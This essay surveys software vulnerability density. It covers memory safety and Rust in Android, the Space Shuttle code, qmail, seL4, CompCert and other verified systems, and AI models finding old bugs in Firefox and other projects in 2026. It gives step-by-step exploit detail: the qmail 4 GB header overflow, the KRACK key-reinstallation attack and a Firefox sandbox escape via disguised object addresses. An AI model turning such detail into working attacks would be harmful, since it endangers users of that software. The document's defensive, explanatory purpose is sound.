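Most of the serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs come from memory-safety mistakes. According to the security blog ThreatDown, these account for 70% of Chromium's serious security bugs. Microsoft has published a similar share for its own products, and Google (2024) calls 70% the industry norm. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA puts the share at two-thirds for programs in memory-unsafe languages.

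Around 2019, Android's developers began writing more of their new code in memory-safe languages. One was Rust, whose compiler rejects code that could break memory safety, except in blocks the programmer marks as unsafe. By Android 13, in 2022, about 21% of new low-level code was in Rust, according to Google (2022). The developers left most of the old C and C++ in place.

Writing new code in memory-safe languages without rewriting old code could work only if old code gets safer with time. If vulnerabilities have an average lifetime of L years, t-year-old code should have e^(t/L) times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. For five-year-old code, that would be 3.4 times fewer with the average lifetime of 4.1 years from Alexopoulos and colleagues, or 7.4 times fewer with the 2.5 years Google uses for its own projects. Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years while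 its developers gradually switch to safe languages over ten years. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell sharply even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing. The formula probably makes old code look safer than it is, because L is based only on vulnerabilities that people have found.

Android's record followed the simulation quite closely. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, 85 in 2022 and a projected 36 in 2024, though The Hacker News (2025) gives the 2024 figure only as under 50. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The latest figures, from November 2025, put it below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

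While these vulnerabilities fell, Android's vulnerabilities of other kinds rose from about 70 in 2019 to at least 110 in 2024, if the counts and percentages cover the same reports. A general loss of interest in searching would have reduced both groups, so it probably does not explain the fall. The new languages are probably the main reason, though the Android team was also making its old code safer in other ways, which may also have contributed.

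Vander Stoep also compares Android's Rust code with its older C and C++ code. People have found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in the older code. The flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder, and the developers fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have stopped attackers from using it anyway, because it leaves forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, and a program that writes into one crashes.

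One case can't support a precise rate, and the Rust code is young. If it is two years old on average and vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, people would have found only about 55% of them so far. Correcting for this would less than double the rate, which is a small change next to a 5,000-fold gap. The C and C++ figure is more doubtful, because Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google counted. It is about 150 times the density that Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD, which is also in C. Compared with OpenBSD's 6.6 per million lines, which includes all kinds of vulnerability, Android's Rust code looks about 33 times better, not 5,000. That is still a big improvement, and it didn't seem to slow programmers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers undid medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

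The Rust compiler applies the same check to every line outside the unsafe blocks, whether or not anyone thinks of testing it, so the check is more like a small proof than a search for bugs. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, where programmers still have to make sure themselves that the code follows some of the rules.

Alice's bug would compile in Rust without errors, and so would a cropping tool that keeps the part of the picture it should delete. If memory safety eliminated 70% of a browser's serious vulnerabilities, attackers could still exploit the other 30%, though Google says memory-safety flaws tend to be the most severe and versatile. Old memory-unsafe code also remains in use, and Android still had more of it than memory-safe code in 2024.

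### What vulnerability databases leave out

Projects have different rules about what gets a CVE number. The Linux kernel received 1,005 from 2006 to 2018, but *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel developer, who argued that this was only a small fraction of its security fixes. In 2024 the kernel's developers took over the numbering and began numbering many more fixes, so comparing yearly totals from before and after the change would reveal very little about the code. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) has since studied the lifetimes of the kernel's entries. OpenBSD's developers also fixed many vulnerabilities in an early audit without reporting them, which is one reason Ozment and Schechter started with version 2.3.

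Companies pay bounties to people who report vulnerabilities, which draws searchers towards the products and types of flaw that pay best. Mozilla offers bounties for Firefox. Shi and colleagues compared the first nine years of data for Firefox and OpenBSD and found that Firefox's density of known vulnerabilities was almost ten times OpenBSD's. Firefox may well be less secure, since it constantly runs code from untrusted websites, but its bounties and larger number of users probably account for part of the gap.

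One vulnerability entry doesn't always correspond to one flaw. A single CVE number for Linux's Bluetooth drivers covers missing checks that came from five changes over eight years. Ozment and Schechter often had to count a bundle of fixes from an outside supplier as one vulnerability, which they said could make OpenBSD look more secure than it was. Conversely, one flaw can appear under several products that share code, so adding up the products' totals counts it more than once.

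Many entries also don't give the type of flaw. Shi and colleagues could find it for only 71 of OpenBSD's 263 vulnerabilities. Even complete entries would describe only the flaws that people have found, and memory errors may be easier to find because memory checkers flag them. The true share of memory-safety flaws may therefore be lower than 70%. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found that different types of flaw had similar lifetimes within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, which suggests that memory errors aren't much easier to find than other flaws.

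## The most careful human projects and the defects found in them

Most of the programs in those records had to compete on price and features, so their developers could not afford to find and fix every bug. A few projects have had developers with the money or the temperament to try, and their results give some idea of how close people can get to bug-free code.

### The Space Shuttle's flight software

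The software that flew the Space Shuttle from 1981 to 2011 controlled its engines, steering and landing. It had about 420,000 lines of code, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), and developers used another 1.4 million lines to build and test it. About 275 people worked on it. A 1993 report from the National Academies put the cost of developing and checking the software at about $100 million a year, or roughly $240 per line of flight code. By comparison, the example budget in the Marcus–Brundage bet is a one-time $100 per line.

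When someone found a fault, the team removed it, looked for the root cause, fixed the step in their process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. NASA then tested each version for another six to nine months before it flew.

*They Write the Right Stuff*, a 1996 magazine article, called the software "bug-free". It reported that the last three versions had one error each and the last 11 had 17 in total, whereas comparable commercial programs would have had 5,000.

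*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), by an engineer who had worked on the software, gives a less flattering account. Orr counted 2,764 errors that the team recorded before the first flight. When Challenger broke up in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the program still contained more than 300 errors, which people found over the next 25 years. If the program was already about 420,000 lines long, it had at least 0.7 errors per thousand lines. At that density, a 10,000-line program would have about seven errors and less than a 0.1% chance of having none.

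The two accounts can both be true. The magazine's figures probably cover only the errors that each new version introduced and that people had found by 1996. They would leave out old errors that nobody had noticed yet.

Seven of the errors that Orr describes could have killed a crew and were on board during flights or launch attempts. None did, because each took an unusual combination of events to trigger. In September 1981, astronauts in a simulator were practising an emergency landing in Spain with all three engines out when the four main computers froze. A routine that redirected fuel needed several cycles to finish its set-up. The third engine had failed about a second after the second, so the routine restarted before the set-up was finished, used a meaningless number to choose its next step, and jumped into unrelated code. The Shuttle carried four computers so that it could survive the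 loss of one, but all four ran the same program and failed in the same way.

The crew switched to a backup system with separately written software, and it worked. By 1996 no crew had needed the backup in flight. But it made the system more complicated. According to Jack Garman's article on the site of the NASA Office of Logic Design, a software problem delayed the first launch after technicians tried to start the backup about 20 minutes before the scheduled lift-off.

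After the simulator incident, the team audited other routines that took several cycles to finish but missed a dangerous one in the same fuel system. An auditor apparently looked at the right variable but decided, because the requirements were confusing, that the sequence could never happen. IBM's engineers found the error in March 1986, after it had been on board for nearly every flight.

Testers could also run the right test and miss the bug. In 1983 a programmer left out a pair of statements that should have enclosed two and a half pages of code. If an astronaut entered an invalid number on a certain display, the program correctly showed an error message but then used the number anyway and overwrote unrelated data. The testers tried invalid numbers, saw the error message and passed the program without checking whether anything else in memory had changed.

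In 1982 a software change set a limit to 1.61 g instead of 0.05 g. The requirements gave the limit in feet per second squared (0.05 × 32.2 = 1.61), and nobody converted it to g. The change looked so simple that the team inspected the code but didn't test it. A crew in training discovered the mistake before the software flew.

The closest call came in 1984. Many small changes had added up to a timing problem in the commands for separating the boosters and the fuel tank. Orr puts the chance of it occurring at one in six. The Shuttle came within six seconds of lift-off on 26 June before an unrelated fault stopped the launch. Engineers noticed the timing problem in July but thought the hardware would tolerate it, until a test on 27 August, hours before the next attempt, showed otherwise.

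Flights stopped for more than two and a half years after Challenger, and the team spent much of the break looking for hidden errors. They found five of the seven during that time. After flights resumed in 1988, nobody found another potentially fatal error that had flown. By 2011 NASA estimated the chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 4,400, compared with 1 in 600 for the first flight. These estimates depend mostly on engineering judgement. By the rule of three, 135 flights without a fatal software failure show only that the risk is probably below 1 in 45.

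### TeX and qmail

Other carefully written programs are largely the work of one person. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist, wrote the typesetting program TeX in the late 1970s and logged every change he made to it. His 1989 article *The Errors of TeX* lists more than 850 entries from ten years, in fifteen categories. Six of the categories are for improvements, such as making the program faster, so there were fewer bugs than entries. One of the bug categories, "surprising scenario", is for problems caused by unforeseen interactions between parts of the program.

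Knuth published the whole TeX program as a book, wrote a test designed to break it that exercises nearly all of its code, and paid people who found bugs. The reward started at $2.56 and eventually reached $327.68. For decades he has made almost no changes except to fix bugs, which should bring the program closer to perfection. In 2021, more than forty years after he started, he was still fixing a few bugs.

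For TeX, correctness mattered more than resistance to attack. Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote the mail server qmail from 1995 to 1998 because he was tired of security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. In March 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. *The qmail security guarantee* covers attacks that use qmail to steal or corrupt other users' data, but excludes bugs in the operating system and attacks that only make the server unavailable.

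Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, attributes qmail's record to fewer bugs per line and fewer lines. In early 1997, qmail had 56% as many words of code as Sendmail. Bernstein saved code partly by letting the operating system do work that Sendmail did itself. Users of both programs can create a file specifying where to forward their mail. Sendmail had its own code to check whether a user was allowed to read that file and to track which user had asked for what. In qmail, a small delivery program runs under the user's account, so the operating system handles both automatically.

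He also split qmail into several programs that didn't trust each other, so that an attacker who took over one would gain little. By 2007 he thought the split had not helped at all, because an attacker who took over one of the parts he had isolated could still do serious harm. He knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases, none of them a security hole, while Sendmail's release notes reported hundreds. More than a million mail servers were running qmail by then, so attackers had good reasons to look for holes.

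Bernstein wrote that the closest qmail had come to a security hole was a 32-bit counter that could overflow. Georgi Guninski, a security researcher, had reported this and two related problems in 2005. Bernstein denied that anyone could exploit them, arguing that "nobody gives gigabytes of memory" to the program that receives mail.

In May 2020 the security company Qualys showed that the problem was exploitable after all. Qualys' *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020) describes an attack on qmail's delivery program, which uses the same code. Every package of qmail that the researchers examined limited the memory of the receiving program, but none limited that of the delivery program. The attack works as follows:

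1. The attacker sends an email with a header line nearly 4 GB long.
2. As the line arrives, qmail moves it to larger and larger blocks of memory, each time asking for an eighth more than it needs.
3. When the line is almost 4 GB long, this comes to about 4.5 GB, which is too large for a 32-bit number. The top part is lost, and qmail reserves only about 0.5 GB.
4. It then copies almost 4 GB into that space and overwrites whatever comes after it.

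The attacker could choose what to overwrite and so run commands as any user except the administrator and a few system accounts. Qualys' patch for the overflow itself added five lines that make qmail refuse very large memory requests.

Bernstein replied that his page had mentioned the assumption for years and that he recommended a memory limit for every part of qmail. According to Qualys' *Re* (2020), he paid no bounty because he considered the problem a flaw in the operating system's startup scripts. *Short notes on qmail security guarantee* (2020) objects that qmail's installation instructions don't mention memory limits. In the same discussion, Zalewski's *Re* (2020) argued that a developer whose program is secure only under unusual limits must make the program check for them. This seems right, since an administrator who followed the instructions got a server that attackers could take over.

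Bernstein released the last version of qmail in 1998, when hardly any mail server had the 8 GB of memory that the attack needs. A judge looking for exploitable bugs that year could reasonably have passed the program. The same code became exploitable later, as servers gained memory.

### seL4 and CompCert

The developers of seL4 and CompCert went further and proved their programs correct. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved that its C code can do only what an abstract specification allows, so the kernel never crashes or reads memory through an invalid address as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

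The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, so the 20 person-years of proof work covered about 435 lines per person-year, or two per working day. Ringer and colleagues report that by 2014 the specifications and proofs had grown to 480,000 lines, about 55 for each line of C, though by then they also covered further security properties. Klein and colleagues reported that testing found 16 defects in the C code and the proof work then found another 144. More testing would have found some of these, but the difference is still striking for such a small program.

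CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C. Its theorem guarantees that if CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program never does anything that the C standard leaves undefined, then the compiled code has the same observable behaviour as the source code. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so users have to try CompCert to find out whether it accepts their programs. Reading past the end of a message is undefined in C, so the theorem does not cover Bob's function.

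The original CompCert had about 35,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. The compiler itself made up 13% of these, or about 4,600 lines, so there were almost seven lines of specification and proof for each line of compiler. The ratio varies between parts. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) describes a step that replaces a function call with the function's own code, which takes about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, put the total effort for a slightly larger version of CompCert at about three person-years. CompCert probably took less effort per line than seL4 partly because its developers wrote it in the proof assistant's own language, while the seL4 team had to reason about C.

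The original CompCert is less than half as long as the 10,000 lines in Marcus's criterion, and seL4 is only a little under 10,000 lines, so people can write nearly that much code and prove that it meets a specification. But the specifications came from experts who spent years on them, not from a conversation with a non-expert.

The two proofs don't combine easily. Gernot Heiser, who leads the seL4 project, has argued against compiling seL4 with CompCert as a way to remove the compiler from seL4's assumptions, because the two proofs use different logics and may not agree on what every C program means. He preferred to compile the kernel with the ordinary compiler GCC and check the result afterwards. Monniaux and Six also mention that seL4 ran too slowly when others compiled it with CompCert.

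### Testing a proved compiler

In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer. Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. In CompCert, it found bugs only in the unverified parts.

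This is some of the best evidence that proofs improve real software, because the researchers used the same test on all the compilers. GCC and LLVM are much larger and make more changes to speed programs up, which gives them more chances to go wrong. But Csmith found bugs in their optimization steps and no such bugs in CompCert's, which its developers had proved correct.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, looked at all the bugs that people had found in CompCert and two extended versions of it. None were in the verified parts. Most were in the last step, where unproved code expands instructions and prints them as text for another program to turn into machine code. For example:

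- One extended version printed "nand" instructions as "and", which gives the opposite result for every bit.
- CompCert printed some instructions that multiply and add with their inputs in the wrong order.
- On four types of processor, the code for copying a block of memory could be wrong if it used the same register for two purposes.

These are ordinary mistakes, and Monniaux and Boulmé think systematic tests of every case would catch them. They also found two bugs in the step that interprets the source code. In one, a program reserved three bytes instead of four because CompCert used the size of a different variable with the same name.

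A few mistakes were in the specifications. CompCert's model of a processor lists which registers each instruction overwrites, and for some instructions the list was incomplete. This apparently never produced a wrong program, because CompCert didn't keep anything important in the missing registers. But a developer could have added an optimization that kept important values there and proved it correct, and the compiler would then have produced faulty code.

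Rocq itself has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that affected CompCert. They consider it very unlikely that someone would trigger such a bug by accident, notice nothing odd, and believe a false theorem. Their assessment might be less reassuring if the author of a proof were trying to get it accepted by any means.

### Bugs next to the proof

Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 when they examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once). By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves.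 They also built a tool to test the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

A similar experiment from April 2026 used a newer program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a library for compressing files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems says that compressing any data of less than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data. (By itself, this would also be true of two functions that do nothing, but the library has other theorems as well.)

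The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author asked an AI agent to attack the library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers on a total of 105.8 million inputs over about 19 hours, and wrote 48 attack files by hand. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found two other bugs.

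One defect in lean-zip was in the code that reads a ZIP file's index. Nobody had proved anything about that code. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several billion gigabytes, and lean-zip tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. The ordinary unzip program checks the listed size against the size of the file.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, calculating the sum as a 64-bit number. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which doesn't fit in 64 bits, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program can then write past the end of that space when it reads a file into it. This is nearly the same mistake as in qmail, with 64 bits instead of 32. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Nothing in the post suggests that it let anyone prove a false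 theorem, but it could make a running program violate a property that had been correctly proved about it.

### Valid proofs that miss the point

Wi-Fi's WPA2 standard had a flaw that careful coding could not have fixed. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that this exchange keeps the key secret, but in 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens found an attack on the exchange, called KRACK.

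When the device receives the third message, it starts using the key and numbers its packets from the beginning. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. The device then reinstalls the same key and restarts the numbering. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

Restarting is dangerous because the key and the packet number together determine a string of bits k, which the device combines with a message m to get the encrypted message c = m ⊕ k. (The symbol ⊕ means that a bit of the result is 1 if exactly one of the two input bits is 1.) If the device uses the same k for two messages, then

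c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

An attacker who can guess the first message can therefore work out the second without learning the key. The theorem was still true, since the key stayed secret. But the model didn't include when a device installs the key, so the proof couldn't rule out installing it twice, and even devices that followed the standard were vulnerable.

In a 2026 case, the mistakes were in the theorems themselves. SP1 Hypercube, from Succinct Labs, is a virtual machine, a program that imitates a processor. It also produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly, which others can check without rerunning the program. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security company Nethermind had verified 62 of the machine's instructions in Lean, using the official specification of RISC-V, a type of processor.

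Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found that only 51 of the 62 had complete and correct proofs:

| Type of instruction | Claimed | Complete and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 |
| Control flow (such as jumps) | 10 | 7 |
| Memory | 11 | 4 |

Three of the other eleven had no theorem. Six instructions that load data from memory had unfinished proofs, which Lean allows if the author marks the gap. Four of the six also had wrong specifications, because their theorems compared an instruction that loads two or four bytes with one that loads a single byte.

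The theorem for another instruction was true but didn't show that the instruction was correct. Because of a copying mistake, it assumed that a certain value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean correctly accepted the proof, which would also have worked for a faulty instruction. When researchers removed the extra assumption, they could prove the intended theorem, so the instruction was correct.

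The last of the eleven, a jump instruction, had a real bug. Under the standard, the machine adds two numbers and rounds the sum down to an even number to get the address of the next instruction. SP1 left out the rounding. If the sum is 1,001, the machine should go to 1,000, but SP1 used 1,001 and crashed because it isn't a multiple of four. The theorem didn't cover this case because it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four. The official RISC-V tests revealed the bug.

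Gunton points out that the proofs were only meant to show that SP1 never accepts a wrong result, and a crash doesn't violate that. Succinct's announcement had also listed many of the assumptions. But a reader told that the company had verified "correctness" would probably not have expected the machine to fail a standard test. An AI-assisted audit found the empty theorem and the wrong specifications by listing what each theorem assumed and concluded, and checking whether that made sense. People could have done the same, but it is tedious.

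### Which failures are most common

The failures of verified systems fall into four groups, though some could go into more than one:

| Kind of failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unproved parts | CompCert's printing step; 11 of the 16 bugs in distributed systems; lean-zip's reading of ZIP indexes |
| Wrong or incomplete specification | KRACK; SP1's load instructions; 3 of the 16 bugs |
| Wrong model of the environment | The memory addresses in Ebner's JavaScript engine |
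| Faulty tools | Lean's runtime; 2 of the 16 bugs |

In both CompCert and the distributed systems, the unproved parts had the most bugs. Developers can find many of these bugs with ordinary tests once they know where to look. They can also extend the proof to cover more of the program.

However, the count may understate the problem of wrong specifications. A fuzzer can easily detect a crash in an unproved part, but it can't detect that a theorem states the wrong property. Testers who share the designers' misunderstanding won't notice the error either. The flaw behind KRACK went unnoticed for more than a decade in one of the most widely used standards in the world.

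Researchers found no bugs in the verified parts, which is also less impressive than it sounds. If the proof checker works, any bug must come from something the theorem doesn't cover. Users care more about how many bugs remain in the whole system, and the Csmith study is unusual in comparing a verified program with its competitors on that basis.

These projects are not a random sample. Suppose 100 equally careful teams each release a program, and people find an average of two vulnerabilities per program over the next ten years. If the vulnerabilities occur independently, about 14 programs will have no known vulnerabilities (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). Those 14 teams may write articles about their methods, even though they were only luckier than the other 86. Bernstein announced his prize before he knew how qmail would fare, which makes his record more convincing, but people still discuss qmail because it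 did so well. Teams that give up on a proof rarely publish anything.

It is also hard to tell which of the teams' methods worked. The Shuttle team had inspections, audits, simulators and a very large budget, and nobody wrote a second version of the software without one of these for comparison. Bernstein changed his mind about one of his main precautions after ten years. To find out what makes code reliable, researchers would need to give the same task to many teams, assign the methods at random, and search equally hard for bugs in each team's code.

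## What AI systems found in long-checked software

Even the most careful teams left bugs in their code, and for a long time other people and fuzzers found them. In 2026, AI systems began searching the same code on a large scale. Each old bug they find is one that human checking missed, so the number they find is a minimum for how many were left.

Anthropic reported early results in February 2026. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in projects that fuzzers had been testing for years, using millions of hours of processor time. The model read the code instead of running it on huge numbers of inputs, as fuzzers do. It looked for mistakes similar to ones that developers had already fixed elsewhere in the code, and worked out which inputs would trigger them.

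### Firefox in the spring of 2026

Mozilla had experimented with AI code reviews since the time of GPT-4, but too many reports were wrong for this to work at scale. In February 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla a set of real bugs. Opus 4.6 found 22 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, according to a commenter on the Linux news site LWN (*Firefox*, 2026). Mozilla's engineers then built their own search system and later ran it with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 security bugs that this model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

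Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, more than in all of 2025, when it fixed 20 to 30 a month. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found another 111 itself. It found about a third of those 111 with Mythos Preview but fixed them in other releases. It found another third with other AI models, and the rest with older techniques such as fuzzing and manual inspection. The older techniques and outside reports therefore led to nearly 80 fixes, about three times the usual monthly total, though some of the outsiders may have used AI too.

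The 271 bugs amount to one per 58,000 lines, using Open Hub's count of 15.6 million lines of C++, C and Rust. If this were the true density and bugs occurred independently, a 10,000-line program would have an 84% chance of having no security bugs. But the true density must have been higher, because Mozilla kept finding more. The figure also excludes bugs unrelated to security.

Not all 271 were old, but some had gone undetected despite a great deal of checking. One had been present for 15 years in the code for the legend element, which captions a group of form fields. To trigger it, the model had to combine a limit on nested function calls, properties that a script had added to an object, and the browser's clean-up of unused memory. These features are in distant parts of the code, so someone reviewing one file would have been unlikely to notice the problem.

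Mozilla gives a high rating to memory errors that ordinary browsing could trigger. To save engineers the time of checking, it assumes that an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone had built a working attack. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, Mythos Preview did turn a set of Firefox bugs into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model produced two.

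### How Mozilla filtered out false reports

A model that only reads code can write a convincing description of a bug that doesn't exist, and developers may need hours to discover the mistake. Mozilla's system therefore requires the model to make the bug happen:

1. Mozilla starts many virtual machines and gives each one a file to search.
2. The prompt tells the model that there is a bug in this part of the code, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case, such as a web page that triggers it.
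3. The model reads the code, forms a guess, writes a test case and runs it.
4. If the memory checker reports an error, the bug is real. If nothing happens, the model can revise the test or drop the idea.
5. The system removes duplicates of known bugs. Engineers then assess what is left, write the fixes and test them.

The prompt in step 2 would be a bad idea without step 4, because a model that assumes there is a bug will probably describe one even if there isn't one.

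For sandbox escapes, Mozilla assumes that an attacker has already taken over the process that displays a page. The model is therefore allowed to rewrite Firefox's own code, as long as the changes run only inside the sandbox. In one case it exploited the way JavaScript engines store values. Many patterns of a 64-bit number mean "not a number", and the engine uses some of them to hold the addresses of objects. The model had the sandboxed process send one of these patterns to the parent process as if it were an ordinary number. The parent process read it as the address of an object, so an attacker could have made the parent use a fake object.

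Some attacks failed because of earlier changes to Firefox's design. JavaScript objects inherit properties from shared objects called prototypes, so a change to one prototype affects every object that relies on it. In recent years several researchers had escaped the sandbox by altering prototypes in the parent process. Mozilla responded by freezing the prototypes by default so that scripts couldn't change them, instead of fixing each case separately. Engineers reading the logs of the AI search saw many attempts to escape this way, which the frozen prototypes had stopped. This is good evidence for removing whole classes of bug, since the change worked against a kind of attacker that hardly existed when Mozilla made it.

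### Later Firefox releases

If the spring campaign had removed most of Firefox's security bugs, later searches should have found fewer. Mozilla wrote in May that there were still bugs to find, and the autumn figures do not clearly show that this has changed.

Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, of which 108 were rated high in severity, 52 moderate and 7 low, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). This was fewer than the earlier 271, but Mozilla was by then releasing new versions about twice as often, a change that Sood (2026) had reported in July in *Firefox is doubling its update pace*. Firefox 159 came two weeks after its predecessor, so it fixed about 84 vulnerabilities per week, compared with 79 internally reported bugs per week for Firefox 150, which fixed 316 after a four-week cycle. The share rated high also barely changed, from 66%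 of the 271 bugs to 65% of the 167.

Comparisons with other releases are harder because Mozilla changed how it counts bugs. It used to group memory bugs found by its own staff under a few CVE numbers, so three numbers covered 316 such bugs in Firefox 150. Mozilla now gives each bug its own number (*Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, 2026). Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, reported 76 vulnerabilities at the end of September, and the new rule may account for part of the rise to 167 a month later. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts are not a reliable measure of security.

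The search had also intensified. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. All 81 were high-severity, according to *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (InternetUA, 2026), and the model also showed that 30 known bugs were more serious than previously thought. Months of searching with Claude models had therefore missed these 81 bugs, except for any that developers had added since. A batch this large can also raise the count for one or two releases.

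Capture–recapture would be useful here to estimate the number of remaining bugs from the overlap between the two companies' lists. The 30 known bugs can't serve as the overlap because they are only the ones whose ratings went up. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, describes a small case in which the overlap was low. Low overlap usually means many bugs remain, but it can also mean that the models specialise in different kinds of bug or that some of the reports are false.

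### Old bugs in other software

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video. OpenBSD's developers had missed the first bug in their own audits. The lifetimes Alexopoulos and colleagues measured imply that only about one vulnerability in 700 should last 27 years and one in 50 should last 16, though their estimates came only from bugs people had found.

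AISLE, a security company, announced in January 2026 that its AI system had found all twelve vulnerabilities fixed in a new OpenSSL release. People had been examining OpenSSL closely since the Heartbleed bug in 2014. Anthropic's models later found another OpenSSL flaw, which Anthropic lists as critical.

AISLE also reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models, which Schneier and Lie take as a sign that Mythos Preview may not be unique. But a commenter on LWN pointed out that in one of these tests AISLE had given the models only the faulty function and an explanation of where its input came from, which is much easier than finding the function among millions of lines. The test still suggests that a cheap model could find such bugs if somebody paid for it to examine every function, but the model would also have to avoid false alarms about the correct ones.

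A second search can find many more bugs. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes the checking of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, which pancake maintains mostly alone, as a hobby. Its code, more than a million lines, had been through years of fuzzing and other checks, then a search with OpenAI's tools early in 2026. After fixing everything that search had found, pancake asked Anthropic to scan the code in October. Two weeks later, pancake received 372 reports, each with a way to reproduce the bug, tested them all and found no false ones. This is up to 0.37 bugs per thousand lines, about 20 times the density of the 271 Firefox bugs. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would have only a 2 or 3% chance of containing no such bugs.

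In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security NEXT reported that attackers were soon exploiting the flaw known as PHP2Shell. It also reported that signs of one problem had appeared in 2024, but that the problem proved difficult to fix. So an AI search may rediscover a bug that people had partly noticed, and a bug can stay in the code because nobody knows how to remove it safely.

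By mid-November the public databases had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* cites the security firm VulnCheck, which credits AI with most of the increase. The total includes flaws in new software, so it doesn't measure how many flaws people had missed in older software. VulnCheck also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. If so, the number they exploit has also roughly doubled, which means the new discoveries can't all be trivial.

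Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that AI systems trying to prove code secure also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

### From candidates to fixes

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals and a ledger of the vulnerabilities that its models find in open-source software. Press reports often use the largest number, but most of the findings behind it have had no outside check. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

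| Stage | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms have examined the finding |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firms consider the bug real |
| Reported | 5,087 | The software's maintainers have received a report |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers have released a fix |

Only 1,862 of the reported findings had gone through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, sometimes at their request, and some of these may be false alarms. Thousands of other findings had been confirmed but not yet reported to maintainers.

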